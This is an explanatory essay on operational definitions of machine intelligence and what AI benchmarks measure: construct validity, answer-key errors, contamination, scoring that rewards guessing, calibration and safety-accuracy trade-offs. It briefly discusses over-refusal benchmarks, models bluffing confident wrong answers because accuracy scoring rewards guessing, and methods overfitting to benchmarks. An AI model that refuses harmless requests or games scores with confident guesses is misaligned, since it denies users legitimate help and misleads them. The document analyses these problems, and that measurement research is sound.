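# Operational definitions of machine intelligence and what capability benchmarks measure

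## What it means to define intelligence by a measurement

An operational definition of machine intelligence defines intelligence in a computer system by a procedure for measuring it. In artificial intelligence (AI), the procedure is usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that turns a system's outputs into a number. Researchers use competing definitions. Some count correct answers, some ask whether a response suits its situation, and others look at how varied a system's outputs are, how widely it achieves goals, how efficiently it learns, or how it compares with people. The choice matters to developers who train a model to be safer, because they must decide what counts as capability before they can measure how much the training reduces it.

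Definitions in words offer little help, partly because there are so many. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered 70-odd: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from individual psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They found that most concern an agent that deals with an environment, succeeds at some goal and adapts when goals or surroundings change. But the definitions can still disagree about whether a particular system is intelligent. One psychologist on the list equates intelligence with the capacity to learn from experience, while the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky equates it with the ability to solve hard problems. A chess program that plays brilliantly but never learns is intelligent by Minsky's definition but not by the psychologist's.

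Arguments about real systems use the word "intelligence" just as loosely. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts researchers who studied the language model GPT-4 and called it an early version of artificial general intelligence with the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who has said that current systems are not as smart as a house cat. Nguyen argues that the two camps are using the same word for different facets of intelligence. The field has mostly worked around this problem by measuring particular abilities, a practice at least as old as Alan Turing's proposal to replace the question of whether machines think with a test.

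### Operationalism and its trouble

The idea that a measurement can supply a concept's whole meaning comes from physics. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached, and at those pressures every existing gauge broke down. He had to work out what "pressure" meant where no instrument could measure it. In a 1927 book, he proposed that a concept is nothing more than the set of operations by which we measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces how this remark became a doctrine that Bridgman himself came to dislike.

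Bridgman's main example was length. A carpenter measures a table with a ruler. An astronomer measures the distance to the moon by timing a light signal there and back, and for a distant star has to rely on a long chain of inference. Bridgman held that different operations define different concepts, which strictly should have different names. He allowed scientists to keep one name where two methods agree over the range they share, but he regarded that as a convenience.

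Psychology had its own version four years earlier, in 1923, when Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "intelligence is what the tests test". Boring called the definition narrow and offered it as a starting point until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. He built on the finding that people who take an intelligence test differ widely, keep roughly the same rank when they retake it, and keep it approximately on a different test. Scores on the arithmetic and verbal parts of a test agree less closely than scores on whole tests do. Boring's explanation was that each part draws on a special ability plus a factor common to all of them. He called this common factor intelligence. He saw no paradox in the low scores of some competent army surgeons, because the tests measured only one of their capacities.

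Taken strictly, though, operationalism implies that every new measurement procedure creates a new concept, because it equates the concept with the procedure. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected in 1966 that this would leave science with endless concepts of length and temperature and no way to unify them. In AI, replacing twenty questions in a mathematics exam would define a new kind of intelligence. If two exams ranked the same systems in opposite orders, their results would not conflict, because they would concern different things. The philosopher Donald Gillies made the related point that a procedure is automatically valid if it fully defines the concept. By that reasoning, a spelling test would be a perfect measure of intelligence if intelligence were defined as the score on that test.

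### Construct validity

Most test designers now accept the reply Cronbach and Meehl gave in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They distinguished the test from the construct, an attribute that nobody observes directly and that test performance is supposed to reflect. On this view, a score is good or bad evidence about the construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the intended construct.

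Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from the set of laws in which it appears, which they called a nomological network, rather than from the test used to measure it. Some of these laws link the construct to things we can observe, and others link it to other constructs. A new test need not introduce a new concept, because two quite different procedures measure the same thing when the network ties both to the same construct. For example, nobody can use one thermometer on both the sun and the air in a room, yet physicists speak of the temperature of both because their theory connects the two measurements.

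People can also come to trust a test more than the standard that first justified it. They first judged temperature by touch. A column of mercury roughly agreed with touch, gave different observers the same reading, and made other regularities clearer, such as the melting points of materials. A theory of molecular motion later explained why it worked, and by then it was more trustworthy than touch. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar change with Alfred Binet's intelligence scale, which psychologists first valued because it agreed with schoolteachers' judgments and later trusted over the teachers.

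The drawback is that validating a test requires a shared theory of what it measures. Suppose one researcher uses "aggressiveness" for open assault only and a colleague includes repressed hostility. The same data may persuade the colleague that a test measures aggressiveness and the researcher that it does not. Two AI researchers who mean different things by "reasoning" have the same problem, and much of the disagreement over what language models can do seems to come from such differences.

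Some of this can be checked with data. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks for the same concept should rank the models alike (convergent validity), and benchmarks for different concepts should agree less (discriminant validity). One of their cases is BBQ, a test of social bias. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong; the correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks (a difference of 0.15 in average correlation, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23). A strict operationalist, who defines bias as whatever the test measures, could not state the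 suspicion that this "bias" score is largely a reasoning score.

### Carnap's four criteria

Construct validity helps people judge a test once they have a concept in mind. Choosing the concept is a separate task, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the most useful account of it. He called it explication, which means replacing a vague concept (the explicandum) with a more exact one (the explicatum). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, lists the four criteria he proposed, each of which is a matter of degree.

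Similarity requires the new concept to preserve the intended uses of the old one, though the two may differ considerably. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) applies the criteria to AI and gives the example of defining intelligence as the time a person needs to run 100 metres. This definition fails on similarity because running time, though easy to measure, is unrelated to what people mean by intelligence.

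Exactness requires rules of use clear enough to connect the concept with the rest of science. Chen complains that a dictionary definition of intelligence in terms of "understanding" and "learning well" is still vague, because those terms are vague too. Comparing people with machines adds a difficulty, since the same word can mean different things for each. For example, an engineer can fill a computer's memory or install more of it, but neither phrase applies literally to a person.

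A fruitful concept supports general laws and predictions. Carnap's example was the whale, which people once called a fish in everyday speech. Zoologists gave up some similarity to everyday usage because excluding whales let them make more true generalizations about the whole category. Simplicity comes last and only decides between candidates that do equally well on the other three criteria.

Carnap held that an explication can be more or less satisfactory for a purpose, but not correct or incorrect, and that several can coexist. Peter Strawson objected that this changes the subject instead of solving the problem. Carnap answered that many philosophical problems arise only from loose wording and disappear once someone makes the wording precise. I think both points apply to intelligence. There is no problem if a researcher defines the word as a coding score and then studies coding, but the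 researcher changes the subject by going on to claim that a machine is cleverer than a person.

"Intelligence" may also turn out to be several things, a possibility Chen takes from Carnap's work on probability. Carnap found that scholars who argued over the true definition of probability had two different explicanda in mind, the support that evidence gives a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no broader concept covered both.

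### Taking a benchmark apart

SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test from August 2024, shows how many decisions go into a single score. A model receives a code repository and a description of a problem, and must change the code to fix the problem.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, according to the page of that name by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many such tests. Each task is derived from an issue reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. Epoch's own runs use the 484 tasks that work on its machines. The choice of tasks already reflects a view of what counts, since it includes fixing established libraries but not designing new programs or persuading a client to ask for less.

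The score also depends on the answer key, a set of unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the repaired code behaves as expected. Epoch AI examined by hand 40 of the issues that none of five leading systems could solve, and judged 14 invalid because their descriptions were unclear or their tests were too strict. Extrapolating to the rest of the unsolved issues gave an error rate of about 6% for the whole set, so even a perfect engineer would fall short of a perfect score.

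The scoring rule turns the result of checking an answer against the key into a score. On SWE-bench Verified, a repair to a real software project counts if it passes the tests, but the project's maintainers apply a different rule. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, hired four active maintainers from three of the projects to review repairs by five models, along with the original human ones. The maintainers would not have merged many of the repairs that passed the tests. Both rules are legitimate standards of competent work, but the same model scores differently under each.

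Aggregation turns 500 verdicts into one number, usually the share of issues solved. A trivial fix therefore counts as much as a hard one, and projects with more issues count for more. The three projects in METR's study make up a quarter of the 12 but supply only 19% of the issues, so they would have more influence if the score were an average of the 12 projects' solve rates.

Finally, a score depends on the harness, the software around the model that supplies its memory, tools and context. Epoch AI reports that the harness has a huge effect on tests in which a model acts over many steps, which makes published scores hard to compare. The setup also affects plain question-and-answer tests. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that one model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, depending on the configuration. Popular testing programs differ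 in how they word the prompt and in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Whoever picks the harness also decides whether "the system" whose intelligence is being measured is the model alone or the model with its tools.

In *ECBD*, Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) propose a scheme adapted from educational testing. It requires designers to state which capability they want to measure, and for what use, before making these other decisions. They must then justify every later choice as a way of gathering evidence about that capability.

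### How carefully designers choose

Few designers do all that. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest check on this point. It started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published from 2018 or 2020 to 2024, depending on the conference. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, a language model narrowed them to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. For each paper, the reviewers recorded the phenomenon the designers wanted to measure, the task they chose to represent it, the metric, and the claims they drew from the results.

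Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were of contested phenomena, with several possible meanings or no clear one. In 61.2% of cases, the phenomenon combined several abilities. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most (81.3%) scored answers at least partly by exact matching against a stored answer, and 40.7% used no other metric. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers said it did.

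These percentages are approximate. Where two reviewers independently coded the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and the team reviewed only conference papers, so it missed benchmarks that companies release on their own. I would not rely on the difference between 47.8% and 50%, but these limitations are unlikely to account for the broad picture. GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics word problems, is an example. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid for grade-school mathematics. Its creators also described it as a probe of reasoning, but the score does not show whether wrong answers came from bad reasoning, misreading the question or slips in arithmetic.

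GSM8K has also become less reliable. Models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because some of the original questions, or close variants, got into the training data, a problem called contamination. Even when nobody cheats, researchers keep whichever methods raise a popular score, so the methods come to fit that test in particular. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

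OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called the test increasingly contaminated and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI later reported that the best models' scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Cronbach and Meehl's argument about coaching schoolchildren helps in judging how much of such a rise is skill. In their account, a test stays valid if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their scores, but becomes a poor measure if it improves only the scores. For a coding model, the equivalent question is whether its work on software outside the benchmark improves too.

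### Performance and capability

Contamination makes a system look more capable than it is. Errors that make a system look less capable are just as common, so it is necessary to distinguish performance (what a system did in one test) from capability (what it can do under favourable conditions).

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tested one of them repeatedly on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. Its engineers kept the tasks and the harness the same and varied only the computing resources. The success rate rose as the limits on those resources loosened, although the model's capability had not changed. Under tight limits, a momentary spike in memory use could shut down an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. Liu and colleagues give another example, in which a model does badly because it responds poorly to the format of the prompt.

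Repeated attempts can reveal capability that a single attempt misses. Bean and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the highest scores came from outputs the models were unlikely to produce, so the models could do the tasks but would usually fail. Whether such a model "can" do the task depends on why someone is asking. A customer who gets one answer cares about the usual case, but an evaluator worried about dangerous abilities has to care about the rare success, since a determined user can try a thousand times. Success on an uncontaminated task is good evidence of capability, but failure is much weaker evidence of its absence, because the tester may not have found the right conditions or the model may have declined to try.

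### Two axes

A safety trade-off is a loss on a capability measure that accompanies a gain on a safety measure, or the reverse. For instance, if a developer trains a model to decline risky requests, its safety score may rise while its capability score falls. Researchers call that fall in capability the alignment tax. The tax is a change in a measured score, so anyone who reports one has already chosen an operational definition of capability, perhaps without noticing.

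Whether safety training reduces a model's capability can depend on how capability is defined. Suppose a model answers 100 medical questions and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. After safety training, it declines 15 of them, 10 that it would have got right and 5 that it would have got wrong, so it now gives 70 right answers and 15 wrong ones. If safety is measured by the number of wrong answers patients receive, it has improved, from 20 to 15. If capability means the share of all questions answered correctly, it has fallen from 80% to 70%. If capability means the share of attempted questions answered correctly, it has risen from 80% to about 82%. If capability means what the model can do under favourable conditions, and the model gives the ten missing answers when a tester rewords the questions, it has not changed.

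Desai and colleagues found that models that did better on refusal benchmarks, which check that a model declines harmful requests, tended to do worse on over-refusal benchmarks, which check whether it also declines harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They also tested whether one underlying trait could predict a model's item-by-item results on two benchmarks as well as two separate traits could. Separate traits were more necessary for refusal and over-refusal than for any other pair of concepts. Because the study compared different models, it does not prove that making a given model more careful must make it more likely to decline harmless requests. Still, a developer who reports only refusal leaves out a related measure on which the model may do poorly.

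Safety measures need the same scrutiny as capability measures. If a developer uses BBQ accuracy as the safety score and a reasoning test as the capability score, the two will tend to rise together because both largely measure reasoning. A real loss of safety or capability could then go unnoticed.

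## Intelligence as giving correct answers

The simplest operational definition of intelligence is accuracy, the share of tasks on which a system's output matches an answer fixed in advance. By this definition, the system with the higher share is more intelligent. School exams and most AI benchmarks work this way.

To state it exactly, let D be a distribution of tasks, and let s(x) be 1 if the system's output on task x matches the answer key and 0 if it does not. Accuracy is the expected value of that score:

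$$A = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[s(x)]$$

A benchmark estimates A by averaging s over its n tasks. If those tasks are a random sample from D, the standard error of the estimate is about √(A(1−A)/n). On a test of 198 questions, a score of 96% therefore has a margin of two standard errors, or almost 3 points, either way.

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) defines accuracy more loosely, as the probability of an acceptable response to an input from a given distribution. It uses "acceptable" rather than "correct" because some systems, such as image generators, have no single correct output. It treats other properties as separate from accuracy, including whether the bad responses follow a pattern and whether the system reports its confidence.

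Scoring each task zero or one and taking the mean assumes that each task has one right answer, that the answer key gives it, that all tasks matter equally, and that all errors are equally bad.

### Four exams and their scores

The table shows four well-known tests that apply the definition. The MMLU figure comes from Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page on the history of such tests. The other scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of the model.

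| Test | Tasks | Top score | Saturated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Above 90% by 2024 | Yes |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 science questions at PhD level | 96.0% (GPT-6 Astra) | Yes |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 43 research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | Yes |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 expert-written questions | 65.0%, with tools (Claude Fable 5.1) | No |

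A benchmark is saturated when top systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. On GPQA Diamond, the six models in OpenAI's comparison scored between 92.6% and 96.0%, a range of about seven questions. Changing the configuration can move a single model's score by more than that, as the 74% to 80% spread in the previous section showed.

FrontierMath Tier 4 went from very hard to saturated within a year. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, one of Anthropic's models scored below 10% in early 2026, and its successor reached 88% in June. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI, which runs the test, keeps private.

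Humanity's Last Exam still separates models. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports a top score of 8.3% when the exam launched and 48.4% in February 2026. The result depends on what the model is allowed to use. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured 55.5% for Claude Fable 5, while OpenAI's table, in which the models had tools, gives 63.8%. Artificial Analysis's overall index combines nine tests. By November 2026, when the company published *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the index still included a subset of Humanity's Last Exam but neither MMLU nor GPQA.

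The scoring rule also limits which tasks an exam can contain. In FrontierMath, the model submits a short computer program that returns its answer, and software checks the result. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that this limits the test to problems whose answer is an integer or another concrete expression, such as a matrix. Problems that ask for a proof are excluded, and a model can earn full marks for the right answer without a sound argument. Scale Labs, which helps run Humanity's Last Exam, similarly acknowledges that a high score on that exam would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but would not by itself show that a system can do research.

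### One right answer, and a key that has it

Exam writers can choose questions with one right answer, but people who use AI models often ask questions that have several. Someone who asks who won the final, without naming the sport or the year, may need to be asked which final they mean. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested models on questions that lacked this kind of detail. Of 471 attempted answers, 52.0% were wrong, and only 27 (5.7%) first stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. Zero-or-one scoring does not reward a model for asking for clarification, which gets the same score as a wrong answer.

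Even when a question has one right answer, the answer key may be wrong. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a month later the organisation had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that every model's score rose on the corrected version while the rankings stayed much the same. The errors had mostly caused correct answers to be marked wrong. They distorted the absolute scores, which people quote as evidence of how capable AI is, more than the comparison between models.

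Humanity's Last Exam has a similar problem. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, describes an audit in which the research organisation FutureHouse checked 321 chemistry and biology questions using an AI agent and independent experts. Peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% or so depended on interpretation, so the assumption of one right answer also fails for them. The organisers had tried to correct the exam before the audit. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* says the organisers paid readers to find mistakes and removed every error that readers correctly reported.

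Ríos blames the way the organisers selected questions, keeping those that leading models failed. For example, suppose 5 of every 100 draft questions have a wrong answer key, and that models correctly answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter discards 76 sound questions and keeps 19. It also keeps all 5 bad ones, because a model that answers them correctly appears to fail. The filter alone raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to about 21%.

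As on SWE-bench Verified, errors in the answer key prevent a model that answers every question correctly from getting a perfect score. The errors FutureHouse found would lower the maximum score on the whole exam by about 4 points. If the other subjects have a similar error rate, the maximum is nearer 70%, and a score of 65% is close to it. Live Science reports that human experts score around 90% in their own fields, which is hard to reconcile with the audit unless the experts made the same errors that appear in the key or the auditors were too strict.

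Equal weighting is more transparent, but it still affects the result. Epoch AI says that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take several days, yet each is worth one point. If all 338 problems were pooled, the 43 hardest, in Tier 4, would make up only 13% of the possible score, so a model could improve a great deal on them with little change in its total.

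### Leaked questions

Contamination inflates accuracy in proportion to how much of the test has leaked. If a model has memorised the answers to a share c of a test and would get a share a of the remaining questions right, it scores c + (1 − c)a. For example, if a is 60% and c is 20%, the model scores 68%. A lookup table that stored every question with its answer would score 100%, which is why philosophers use such a table as a thought experiment about whether correct outputs are enough for intelligence.

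Outsiders can rarely measure c, because companies keep most of their training data private, so they have to infer it by comparing scores on old and new questions. OpenAI made this comparison with ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original test. Because descriptions of the older flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second version from flaws that became known between June and August 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on it. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. These drops of 61 and 73 points are consistent with heavy leakage, but they don't measure the leakage rate, because the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit.

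Test designers try to prevent the problem by keeping questions secret. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set that its organisers use to check whether models have overfitted to the public one. The organisers also looked for public questions that a model could answer only with web search, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to part of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that OpenAI had 28 of the original version's 48 private problems, with their solutions, while Epoch held back the other 20. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in at least one of two runs (pass@2): five of the 20 held back (25%) and three of the 28 OpenAI had (11%). These results show no sign of an unfair advantage, though eight solved problems are too few to rule one out.

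### Why accuracy rewards guessing

When a benchmark scores only accuracy, a model that doesn't know an answer will score better on average by guessing than by declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a major reason language models produce confident falsehoods, known as hallucinations. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

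On their account, the errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns the patterns in a large body of text. Some facts follow no pattern, such as a person's birthday, which can't be worked out from other people's. A model that has rarely seen such a fact has little basis for an answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

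Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but exam scoring discourages this. Declining to answer scores 0, while an answer with probability p of being right scores p on average, which is more than 0 even when p is small. So a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits it doesn't know, and developers who select for high scores will tend to select the guesser. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know". FrontierMath's instructions likewise give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong or missing one, and a model that works for too long must submit an answer.

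Guessing can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. System A can answer 60 correctly without guessing and guesses the other 40, so it gets about 10 of those right and scores about 70, with about 30 errors. System B can answer 65 correctly without guessing and leaves the other 35 blank, so it scores 65 with no errors. Judged by accuracy, A is more intelligent, although B can answer more questions without guessing. If the examiner deducts one point for each error, A's score drops to about 40 and B's stays at 65.

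A much smaller penalty would still put B ahead, as long as it is more than a sixth of a point. At a third of a point, blind guessing gains nothing on average, and the scores become 60 for A and 65 for B, the number of answers each system knows.

Kalai and colleagues propose a general version of this penalty. The examiner chooses a confidence threshold t, awards 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts t/(1 − t) points for an error. A system with a probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) if it answers, which is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for every test to state the threshold, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers. If the instructions omit it, the same cautious model could rank first or last depending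 on the penalty.

Some tests already deduct points for errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong guesses but not declined questions, and cites Kalai and colleagues as a reason. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, scores models from −100 to 100, where 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but that a model from Anthropic ranked first once errors were penalised, because it made fewer of them.

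Counting only errors would be no better, because a model that declines every question makes no errors but is useless. In a later ranking by Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, while a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%.

Better scoring would probably not end hallucination, since guessing is only one of its causes. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents the argument about exams alongside two others: that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs, as a 2024 proof showed, and that developers train models on human ratings, even though people prefer answers that agree with them. Both are compatible with the argument about exams, because optimising a model for tests that reward guessing can add to the errors it would make anyway.

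### How sure the system sounds

A wrong answer does less damage if the reader can tell that it is doubtful. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Accuracy doesn't measure calibration, so two systems can get the same score even if one flags its errors as uncertain and the other presents them as fact.

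Today's models are closer to the second kind. *Wrong with Confidence* found that models hedged, with words such as "probably" or "I think", in only 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The difference was too small for a reader to rely on. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, a reader judging only by the hedging would identify the wrong one 56% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss.

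The models may be able to estimate whether their answers are correct better than their wording suggests. The *System Hallucination Scale* paper cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when asked to rate their own answers. If so, poor hedging is partly a result of training, which developers can change. But Scale Labs reports that models were systematically overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam, so calibration on easier questions may not carry over to hard ones.

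### When accuracy improves and safety does not

In medicine, it matters which errors a system makes, how harmful they are and how confident it was. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured all three. They gave 34 publicly released models 200 text-only multiple-choice questions in radiology. Before the test, a radiologist labelled each of the 865 answer options. An option was high-risk if acting on it could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement, and unsafe if it directly supported a dangerous diagnosis or recommendation. A third label marked options that contradicted the medical evidence.

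They also asked each model the same question repeatedly and measured its confidence by the consistency of its answers. They counted a wrong answer as dangerous overconfidence if it was labeled high-risk or unsafe and had a confidence of at least 0.80, where 1 means the model gave the same answer every time.

Each model answered every question under six conditions. In the closed-book condition, it saw only the question and the options. In the clean-evidence condition, it also saw a short explanation, written by the radiologist, that supported the right answer. The conflict-evidence condition added a distracting sentence to that explanation. In standard retrieval, software looked up relevant passages in a radiology reference work, and in agentic retrieval, a system searched in several steps and wrote a report for the model. The last condition gave the model as much retrieved text as its input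 could hold. The figures are averages over the 34 models, as percentages of all questions.

| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Unsafe answers | Contradictions | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 73.5 | 12.0 | 1.8 | 12.7 | 8.0 |
| Clean evidence | 94.1 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Conflict evidence | 92.5 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Standard retrieval | 76.0 | 9.6 | 1.9 | 11.7 | 5.7 |
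| Agentic retrieval | 78.1 | 10.3 | 1.6 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| Maximum context | 74.0 | 10.6 | 2.0 | 11.6 | 6.0 |

Agentic retrieval is the clearest case of accuracy improving while safety does not. It raised accuracy by 4.6 points over the closed-book condition, but dangerous overconfidence stayed at 8.0%. Of the 34 models, 14 improved on that measure and 18 got worse. Because there were fewer wrong answers overall, the share that were confidently harmful rose from 30% to about 37%. A hospital that chose between the two retrieval systems by accuracy would pick the agentic one and get more dangerous overconfidence, 8.0% instead of 5.7%. Conversely, filling the model's input with text hardly changed accuracy but cut dangerous overconfidence by a quarter.

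Accuracy does diverge from the paper's other measures, but less than the title suggests, and mainly from confidence. High-risk errors made up between 40% and 47% of wrong answers in every condition, so they mostly rose and fell with the total number of errors. For example, Wind and colleagues stress that one distracting sentence lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points but raised high-risk errors by about a third. Wrong answers of all kinds also rose by about a quarter, from 5.9% to 7.5%.

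A doctor also could not have used the models' confidence to filter out the dangerous answers. In the closed-book condition, average confidence was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. With agentic retrieval, the gap shrank to less than 4 points. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers from the same model changed the results by less than a point. Wind and colleagues also had groups of three models vote, but in the closed-book condition all three chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of questions, so unanimous agreement could still mislead a doctor.

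The high-risk errors were concentrated in a few questions. In the closed-book condition, 15 of the 200 questions each drew high-risk errors from more than half of the models, and on the worst question all 34 models were wrong and 33 gave answers that could harm a patient. An average that weights every question equally can hide a small group of questions like these.

These results come from text questions in a single specialty and do not cover the leading proprietary models. The large gains from clean evidence are an upper limit that no hospital could count on reaching, because the radiologist knew the answers when writing the explanations.

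### Who sets the weights

Defenders of accuracy can reply that these problems call for a better scoring rule and don't undermine the basic idea. An examiner can give credit for declining to answer, deduct more for harmful errors than for harmless ones, and deduct most for harmful errors made with confidence. The resulting score takes account of everything the clinical study measured, but someone has to choose the size of each credit and deduction, and that choice can determine the result.

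For example, suppose a hospital scores each of the two retrieval systems by its accuracy minus w times its rate of dangerous overconfidence. Standard retrieval gets 76.0 − 5.7w and agentic retrieval gets 78.1 − 8.0w, so the agentic system scores higher only if w is below about 0.9. A hospital that considers a confident, harmful error as bad as one lost correct answer (w = 1) would therefore rank standard retrieval first, and most patients would surely set w much higher.

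Experts may not agree on which errors are harmful. When a second radiologist relabelled the options without seeing the original labels, the two agreed on whether an option was high-risk only 59.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. The second reader, who was less experienced, applied the high-risk label more broadly. Kalai and colleagues accept that an ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but call this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They would accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds as long as the instructions state them. Stating the thresholds is fair to the models, but a hospital would still not know which model to use.

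There is no accepted way to choose the weights. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, notes that making a model safer can reduce its accuracy and that there is no framework for handling such trade-offs. Developers have an interest in weights that favour their own models. Hospitals and regulators know more about the harm, and patients suffer it, but these groups rarely design benchmarks. Publishing the number of answers of each kind alongside any combined score would at least let each group apply its own weights.

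The weights also affect whether safety training appears to reduce capability. In the medical example from the previous section, training made a model lose 10 correct answers and avoid 5 wrong ones. If the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 2 points, the model's score falls and the developer reports an alignment tax. With a penalty above 2 points, the score rises and the same training looks like an improvement in capability.

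## Intelligence as responding appropriately to context

Much of what people type to an AI model has no answer key. Nobody can store in advance the one right condolence note, or the one right reply to a friend who wonders whether to leave a job, yet some replies clearly suit the situation and others don't. Another operational definition therefore identifies intelligence with contextual appropriateness, which is how well an output fits the situation, the people in it and the norms that apply. If y is the system's response to a situation x, its score is

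$$C = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[J(x, y)]$$

where J(x, y) is a judge's verdict on that response. The formula looks like the one for accuracy, but a judge has replaced the answer key, so the result depends on who the judge is and what question the judge has to answer.

### From Descartes to Turing

René Descartes proposed a test of this kind in 1637, in part V of the *Discourse on the Method*. He imagined a machine in the shape of a human body and asked how anyone could tell it from a person. He allowed that it might utter words, even words that suited what was happening to it. Touched in one place, it might ask what you wanted, and touched in another, it might cry out that you were hurting it. But he thought it could never arrange words in different ways to answer the sense of whatever someone said to it, which even the dullest people can do. (Noam Chomsky later drew on this passage for his account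 of creative language use.)

His argument was that a machine acts only from the arrangement of its parts, so it would need a separate arrangement for every situation, and in practice no machine could hold enough of them. He considered reason, by contrast, a universal instrument that works in any situation.

Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950 turned this kind of test into a procedure. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes its original form: an interrogator exchanges written messages with a woman and with a man who pretends to be her, then has to say which is the woman. Turing replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. He also predicted that, around the year 2000, the interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. People often quote this prediction as the pass mark, but it was not his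 criterion.

### Block's lookup machine

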